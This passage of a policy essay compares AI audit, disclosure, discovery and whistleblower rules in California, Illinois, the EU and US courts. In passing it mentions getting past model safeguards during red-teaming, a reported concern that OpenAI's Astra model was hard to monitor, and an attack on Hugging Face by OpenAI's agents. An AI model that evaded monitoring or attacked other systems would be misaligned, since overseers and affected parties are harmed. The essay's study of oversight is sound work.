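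AB 1405, the second law, has more force. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who wants to offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit from 1 January 2029 must first join a public register. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework seems to qualify. A laboratory test of whether a model can help make a weapon might not, because it measures the model rather than the company's controls.

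Registered auditors must meet stricter independence rules than Illinois sets. They can't audit anything they materially designed, built or operated for the client. They can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months, and people working on an audit can't negotiate for a job there until they finish. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year before joining the client, but under the final version they can accept an offer the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules are deemed to meet the independence requirements.

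The legislature also dropped a clause from earlier versions of AB 1405 that would have restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information. As enacted, the law leaves confidentiality largely to contracts, accountants' professional rules, and trade secret law. The omission is strange because auditors' work depends on companies trusting them with secrets.

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report goes to the client, and no one has to publish it. The report must state what the auditor was unable to assess and where the evidence or access had material gaps. Auditors must also keep, for ten years, documents that show the basis of their results. A firm doing similar work in Illinois under a ban on copying might find it hard to keep such records.

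| | Illinois audit | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Who may audit? | Any competent firm without a financial interest in the developer | Anyone, but only designated organisations have the state's recognition | For covered audits, only registered auditors |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Nobody in advance, though the agency can remove an auditor for violations |
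| What is public? | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for auditors | The auditor's registration details and procedures, with trade secrets removed |
| Who receives the results? | The developer, then the state and public in redacted form | The law doesn't say | The client |
| When does it start? | 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The public will therefore learn a good deal about California's auditors but very little about what they find. Under SB 813, designated organisations also report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and relevant changes in their funding, but not on their findings. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, argues that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. An obvious first step would be to combine the two states' rules by requiring an annual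 audit, as in Illinois, by an auditor that California has vetted.

### Four levels of assurance

A favourable audit opinion deserves much more trust if the auditor spent months interviewing staff and testing the systems directly than if the auditor spent a week with documents the company selected. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell these kinds of audit apart.

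Level 1 matches the best assessments done today. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, such as whether a chatbot's safeguards resisted a set of attacks. The paper recommends this level as the starting point for frontier AI in general.

At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims, and examines risks across the whole company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The company-wide scope matters because an accurate test of one part can mislead. The public version of a model might pass every test while employees use an internal version with its safeguards turned off.

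Levels 3 and 4 would cover the full range of a company's systems, processes and risks, and leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so an audit today can catch mistakes, neglect and careless lies, but might not catch a developer that had prepared a convincing false record.

Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, records of how the company trained it and allocated computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. The Illinois law would permit an audit at roughly level 2, since it covers the company's controls and guarantees access to unredacted documents. A developer that used every restriction the Act allows might keep the audit closer to level 1.

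Brundage and colleagues think audits can increase transparency without an equal loss of security. They would let auditors see more but limit how many auditors see it. Only part of the audit team might read the most sensitive files, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, they suggest technical tools such as AI-written summaries.

Auditors would also produce a full report for the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted copy for everyone else. Every version should explain what the audit covered, its level of assurance and the reasons for its conclusions. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the verdict. This seems better than the arrangement in Illinois, where the developer edits the report before the state sees it.

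An accurate audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. It also recommends occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as management, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the rest. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois suits the slow-moving matters but is less useful to a customer who wants to know about a model released last month.

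To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects US accounting firms. It would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. California's AB 1405 takes a step in this direction, but it expressly empowers the agency to investigate an auditor only after the agency receives a report of a violation, and nobody may report a poor audit that pleases the client.

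### The White House Accord

The federal government has also asked for outside auditors, without passing a law. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, but its four commitments had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House published on 3 December after meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

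By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to convene an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before there are any standards to check, and each company will apparently write its own standards. The pledges are voluntary. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

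The Accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it has no rules on qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The problem would be worse if the evaluator had helped to design the controls. Anthropic and OpenAI might argue that the outside evaluators who already work inside their companies satisfy the pledge.

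Desai's criticism is fair, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would probably benefit from the rules she wants. She also usefully distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how a model behaves and how someone might attack it, from assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Neither group automatically knows how to do the other's job. An accounting firm with only its professional licence would be a poor judge of a biology test, and a good biologist could easily miss that a company had changed its records.

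Even so, the deadline could be useful, because by January outsiders should be able to ask each of the six companies which auditor it hired, what it hired them to examine, and on what terms. If a company refused to answer, its customers would have little reason to rely on the audit.

### Researchers who study a product in use

Some harms appear only after millions of people have started using a product. The company can see the patterns in its own data, and an annual auditor checking controls might never look for them. The European Union has given outside researchers a route to such data through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. The route works like this:

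1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing the results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the application. For many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland. If it approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
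3. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
4. The regulator decides within another 15 days whether to change the request.

The research must concern "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and public health, or the platform's measures against them. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 let regulators set conditions, such as requiring the researcher to work in a secure computing environment.

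Article 40 is stronger than the American audit rules in one important way. A public authority chooses who gets access and rules on the company's secrecy objections, whereas in Illinois the developer picks its auditor and makes the redactions. A platform that claims a trade secret must suggest another way to answer the researcher's question.

However, Article 40 doesn't cover AI models as such. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It could cover a chatbot that is part of a large social network or that counts as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But a developer that sells its model only to other businesses might never qualify, even if it has great influence. The EU AI Act gives researchers no comparable right.

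Platforms have also resisted. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Access to public data is a simpler right under the same article and involves no company secrets. Getting confidential data from an unwilling company will probably be slower.

### Legal protection for people who test without an invitation

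Many people look for flaws in AI models without a contract or a regulator's approval. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent may type the same words as somebody who wants to produce one. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid such requests whatever the motive. The developer can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit under contract law or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

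Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Because it concerns security flaws, it also may not cover someone who tests whether a model gives biased or dangerous advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks. It thought many of the obstacles they described, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their own services, not from that law.

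Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, developers would not suspend these researchers' accounts for that work. Because a developer could abuse the power to decide who counts as a researcher, the paper suggests having independent institutions vet researchers or giving suspended users a transparent appeal.

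The EU's Code of Practice adopts part of this idea. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. The developer can use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a serious risk.

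This is a reasonable compromise for a flaw that a developer can fix in six weeks. The exception does not settle the hard cases, because some ways around a model's safeguards take much longer to close and the developer will be the first to decide whether a case is exceptional.

Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. They attach this condition to avoid a "liability gap", in which a tester who did real damage could not be held responsible. Protection should depend on how people behave, not where they work. A hobbyist who finds a way past a model's safeguards, tells the developer first and leaves the working instructions out of the published account has taken the same care as a professional laboratory and should get the same protection.

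## The case for disclosure through courts and whistleblowers

A developer writes its own safety framework, fills in its own regulatory forms and knows better than its auditor which records exist. Even an honest developer will leave out things that nobody required it to mention. Someone who suspects that a product has harmed them, or that a company is breaking its own safety rules, may need an internal email or log that the company never meant to share. A court can order the company to produce it, and an employee who has seen it can tell the authorities that it exists.

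Disclosure through courts and disclosure through whistleblowers often depend on each other. A judge won't order a company to open its files just to satisfy someone's curiosity, so a claimant needs some evidence before the case begins, and it may have to come from an insider. An insider who reports a problem may need a court to stop the company from retaliating.

### How courts handle secrets

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, within reason. Lawyers call this discovery. Trade secrets are not exempt from it, but the judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. The details vary, but most orders in technology cases sort documents into classes like these:

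| Label | Typical contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Ordinary business records | Lawyers, experts, the court, and the other side's staff who need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Research, prices, business plans | Outside lawyers, approved experts and the court, but not the other side's managers |
| Source code | Code, and sometimes training data | The same lawyers and experts, on a computer that the owner controls |

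The company that produces a document chooses its confidentiality label, but must justify the label if the other side objects. Experts must sign a promise to obey the court's protective order before they read anything, and the company can object to an expert who, for instance, also advises a rival. Readers may generally use the documents only for that lawsuit, and must return or destroy them afterwards. A judge can punish a lawyer who breaks the order, which makes the order a stronger guarantee than an ordinary confidentiality contract.

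The last class works like a reading room in an archive. After a group of authors sued OpenAI over copyright, the two sides agreed in 2024 to let the authors' lawyers inspect training data in a secured room at the company's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to leave phones and cameras outside. Illinois will let developers impose similar conditions on their auditors.

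### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models. Other publishers brought similar cases, and together they now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers wanted the training data to see what OpenAI had copied, and ChatGPT's conversation logs to see whether it repeats their articles to users.

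OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that it controlled. By November 2024 the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search. That month OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. The company recovered much of the material but not the file names or folder structure, so the publishers had to repeat a lot of the work. The publishers didn't accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. Holding a search on the data owner's machines protects the owner's secrets, but it also gives the owner control over the other side's work.

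Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in the publishers' copyright suit in November 2025. In December, she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider. OpenAI had offered to run a search and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That would have exposed fewer users, but the other logs could matter to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang also wondered why OpenAI had paid to remove identifying details from all 20 million logs if it never intended to produce them.

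District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that persuaded the judges that users' privacy was safe enough: the removal of identifying details, the protective order, and the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. These are real protections, but people type so much about themselves into chatbots that removing names may not always hide who they are. Users had no say, and for several months in 2025 the court had even made OpenAI keep conversations they had deleted.

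In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 such outputs, and a count of verbatim copies leaves out close paraphrases. Outsiders can't check how the expert counted, because the full brief is under seal and the logs are confidential. The publishers' lawyers can, which is much better than having to trust OpenAI's account.

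US courts presume that the public may see what the parties file for a judge to rely on, unless there is good reason to seal it. Documents that the two sides only exchange with each other stay private. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". A company would be unlikely to include such a message in a transparency report. The publishers naturally picked messages that helped them, but OpenAI could answer in its own filings, which is harder to do with an anonymous leak.

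Discovery also depends on each side admitting what it has. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. If this is true, some of the 150 hours of searching by hand were unnecessary.

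All this is slow and expensive. The Times reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024 alone, which few people with a grievance against a developer could afford. The first order for the logs came almost two years after the suit began, and by November 2026 the court still hadn't decided whether the copying was lawful. Such a delay may be tolerable in a dispute over compensation for past copying, but it would be much less tolerable if the hidden document showed that a model now in use was dangerous.

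The subject of a lawsuit also limits what it discloses. Researchers could learn a great deal about how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice from twenty million conversations, but the publishers' lawyers have the logs only to argue about copyright. A lawsuit about safety would bring out different records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, may be such a lawsuit.

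### A right to an explanation

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on trade secrets in a far smaller dispute. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check indicated that she could not pay. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had carried out the check, how it had reached that result, but the firm told her little, citing trade secrets.

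EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

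A firm that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied people a right of access where it would endanger a trade secret. The court held this incompatible with EU law, because a legislature can't settle the balance in advance for every case.

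This seems a good way to treat ordinary people's claims. The woman doesn't need to hire an expert or win a dispute over discovery, and the firm's rivals learn nothing. The kind of explanation the court suggested also suits models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. A lender could rerun the application with a higher income and report whether the answer changed. With a language model, the lender would have to repeat the test, because answers can vary between identical runs.

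The right is narrow, however. It covers decisions that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The person's claim is against the organisation that uses their data to reach the decision, and that organisation may know little about a model it bought from someone else. An explanation of one decision won't reveal how the developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities, since those tests don't concern any particular person's data.

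### What SB 53 lets employees report

Employees can often reveal a safety problem sooner than a lawsuit can, because they may see it before anyone is harmed. SB 53 protects them in two ways, one of which press coverage often misses.

California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency or to a responsible person at work. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so the general law now also protects staff who report these violations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees previously had no such protection for correcting their company's statements about its safety framework.

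The imaginary developer from earlier requires two employees to act together to unlock its model weights. If a junior engineer noticed that one colleague held both keys, she could report it to the attorney general, whether or not safety was part of her job. She would need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company was breaking its published rule.

She would have less protection if the company had never promised to use two keys. SB 53 lets people report a danger that breaks no rule only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. In this part of the Act, critical safety incidents include a theft of weights that damages property,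 so a security engineer might be covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the courts may have to decide.

A covered employee may report to:

- the state attorney general, including through an existing hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports, and may not punish people for making them. An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then must prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can halt the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order.

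Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person each month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Directors would otherwise hear about safety mainly from the executives they supervise, so this may be one of the more useful provisions in the Act. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the Act for the channel and for making companies tell staff about their rights.

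An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation covers only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore be left unprotected if the company identifies them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Act doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify them, and the small number of covered employees will make that easier.

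### How the legislature narrowed the bill

Early drafts of SB 53 protected every employee, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, removed protection for most of these people. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, about the late changes, and he said he couldn't recall the details. It also emailed his office to ask who had been involved, and a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill in several significant ways to address opposition, for example by dropping independent audits.

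Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the Public Press. He argued that if too many people qualified, more would use the protections unfairly, and that developers' worries about their trade secrets deserved weight. His argument is reasonable for public disclosures but weaker as a reason to exclude contractors from making reports to the attorney general, because those reports are exempt from public-records requests and officials must consider trade secrets before passing them on. Developers often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so contractors may be the first to find a serious one.

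SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers before harm occurs. The Public Press also reported that it does so only when they predict a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI, but the California Legislature's text doesn't support this. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Covered employees may report a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk" before any harm occurs, and the risk may involve a person using the model to make a weapon. Any employee can also report a breach of the Act before it hurts anyone.

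Critics are right that SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident is very high. To be protected, an employee who foresaw 49 deaths, or hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, would have to find a law that the company was breaking. Few people can estimate a new technology's death toll that precisely, so a cautious employee may say nothing. New York's existing whistleblower law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims, and it covers contractors.

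The penalties for retaliation are also light. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum state fine at $10,000, compared with $1 million for breaking most of SB 53's other rules. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a large developer, which might worry more about a lawsuit. The employee could win damages and legal fees, and could use discovery to obtain the company's emails about the dismissal.

It's also unclear what the attorney general would do with a report of a danger that breaks no law, because SB 53 gives no official the power to order a developer to make a lawful model safer. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports, with names removed, so the public may learn how many were made.

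### Reporting to the AI Office

The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language. The tool encrypts the report and gives the sender a private inbox where officials can ask questions. The inbox is very useful because anonymous reports are often too vague to investigate without follow-up questions.

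For its first eight months, the tool let people report in secret but gave them little legal protection. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive did not cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, so before then a company that identified the sender might have been able to fire that person lawfully.

The directive protects more people than SB 53. It covers contractors, shareholders, volunteers, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but the harm they report doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths. However, they must be reporting a breach of EU law, whereas SB 53's covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law.

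Most of the leading developers' staff work in the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco reported to the EU's AI Office and the company then fired her, a European court might be unable to help. SB 53 might not protect her either, because the AI Office is not one of the recipients it lists. She might be safer telling the attorney general first.

### Agreements not to criticise

Before California passed SB 53, OpenAI used contracts to keep former staff quiet. In May 2024 it emerged that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their shares in OpenAI, which could be worth far more than their salaries. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Senate hearing that September that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it. After protests, OpenAI said it would release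 former employees from these terms.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with directors, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

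In the Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*, Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave OpenAI credit for dropping the agreements but said employees might still fear being "fired and sued for damages". SB 53 has since reduced that fear for reports to officials. An agreement that threatened a safety employee's shares for talking to the attorney general would now appear unlawful, but the Act doesn't stop a developer from making the same threat about talking to a newspaper.

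### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

OpenAI says that the three employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports the company's claim that each broke its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed "strongly" with the employees' safety recommendations.

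The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his post: "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three say that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also deny telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor.

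Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access. The reason she gives for her dismissal fits OpenAI's statement that not all of the misconduct involved METR, and makes it somewhat less likely that a single motive explains all three dismissals, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had a good reason for any of them.

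Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. The researchers describe what they heard in private conversations, while OpenAI has described a category of misconduct without naming any mishandled document. A company may have legitimate reasons not to publish its complaints about former staff, but it can still send the complaints to those staff in writing, as Balesni has invited OpenAI to do. METR declined to comment to NPR.

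In April 2024, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said his supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might not help him. The Act doesn't protect what he told METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor a person with authority over him. He would probably have to show that OpenAI was really punishing him for something else, such as warning his own managers about a catastrophic risk. Whichever side is right, other employees now have reason to say less to evaluators, because OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which conversations were acceptable. ABC News' *OpenAI fires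 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers fear the dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

### Journalists and outside experts

SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public disclosure either, even in an emergency, and there are good reasons for caution. Someone who leaks to a newspaper chooses which pages to send, and the most alarming page may mislead without the rest. The company may be unable to correct the story without revealing more secrets. Few employees can be sure that a document is safe to publish, and a reporter has no duty to protect a developer's security plans.

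But a blanket rule against going public leaves employees with no recourse if officials ignore them. The EU directive therefore protects an employee who goes public after reporting the breach to an authority, if the authority has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She does not have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or that the authority is colluding with the company. A company with a secret to protect can usually avoid publicity under this rule by fixing the problem promptly.

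Outside experts are less risky recipients than newspapers because they can promise confidentiality, and they may understand the information better than the attorney general's staff. California will soon have criteria for choosing some of them, because SB 813 requires the state to designate organisations that can assess AI risks. The legislature could add those organisations to SB 53's list of permitted recipients. An employee could then ask one of them whether a worrying test result was as bad as it looked before deciding whether to report it to the state. The legislature would have to exclude any organisation that the employee's company was paying at the time.

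## Whether published information tells readers what the rules intend

Fewer people would need a lawsuit or a whistleblower if companies' published documents answered their questions. Supporters of publication think the documents can do this, or could under better rules, while people who prefer confidential files or audits doubt it. By December 2026, companies had published enough to test both views.

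### Three fallacies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws on training data rest on three mistakes. Two of those colleagues, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the criticism comes from people who want disclosure to succeed.

A required disclosure doesn't always serve the aim behind it. For example, legislators say they want to protect copyright but require developers to disclose facts that don't let anyone do so. The paper calls this the specification gap, and looks for it by matching each aim with the least information needed to achieve it. A customer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a truthful yes or no, which California's AB 2013 requires. Someone who wants to know whether the data represents society fairly needs a large random sample of it, which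 no publication law requires. Even that sample wouldn't show whether the model is fair, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training.

The second is the enforcement gap, where the law imposes a duty but provides no way to check that companies have met it honestly. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general can probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Officials would also struggle to check a summary, since nobody can tell from a finished model whether the developer licensed its data or what it paid data labellers.

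Advocates of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, which Shen and colleagues think is a less favorable comparison than it seems. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

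Accurate information can change what companies do only if readers understand it, they have another product to switch to, and the company cares about losing them. Overlooking these conditions is the third mistake. If every capable model was trained on much the same scraped web pages, a customer who objects has no alternative. Shen and colleagues call this the impact gap.

Companies can also respond by over-reporting. After US food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be punished for declaring sesame needlessly than for leaving it out. Google's AB 2013 statement looks similar. In one brief text covering its generative AI services from Search to YouTube, Google acknowledges that datasets "may include or reference" protected material. That wording would be very hard to prove false and is almost useless to a copyright owner.

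Shen and colleagues would keep these duties but give each one a clear aim and a standard format. They also recommend writing the disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else.

### What a novelist can find out

A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her latest book might start with the California statements. OpenAI's lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic's is more detailed, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the statements they read, including Google's, is specific enough to protect a copyright owner. The legislature is partly to blame, because the bill originally required "a description" of the data, and after industry groups objected, committee amendments reduced this to "a high-level summary". PYMNTS's *AI Developers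 Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) notes that the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic kept closely to that phrase.

The European summaries should give her more, because the EU template requires a list of the most heavily used websites. But *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used. With the version, she could have searched the archive for her own pages. She still might not have found the book, since a developer could have got it from an ebook collection or a pirate site.

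She could also ask the model to recite her opening chapter. If it can't, she has learned little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. A short match isn't conclusive either. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. A whole chapter would be much stronger evidence that the model was trained on her text.

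The novelist needs what the paper calls membership access, where she submits her book and the developer tells her whether it is in the training data. No current law requires this. Even if one did, the developer would have to decide whether a long quotation in a review counts as a match, and she couldn't check the answer without seeing the data. A developer might also fear that a rival would send millions of queries to map its sources. Limiting queries to owners asking about their own works would mostly address this.

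Suing over a bad summary wouldn't help her much. Under California's unfair competition law, she would have to show that the failure to disclose, not just the copying, cost her money. She could then win a court order or get money back, but not a penalty. A copyright suit would make more sense, and a frank summary would make one easier to bring, so a developer's lawyers have a good reason to keep the summary vague. If the courts decide that training on books is fair use, even a complete summary wouldn't give her a claim over the training itself.

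She has slightly better options in Europe. The AI Office has launched a complaints tool, according to Mätzler. The template also requires providers to name their crawlers, which would let her block them from her website, though this would only protect work the developer hasn't already copied. When the Dublin researchers checked in August, some companies, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers.

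### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Training data is one of the subjects AI companies disclose least about, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025). This latest edition of the index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from data sources and carbon emissions to protection for whistleblowers. Each indicator comes with notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and a company's score is the number it satisfies for its flagship model. Companies can clarify their practices before the scores are final.

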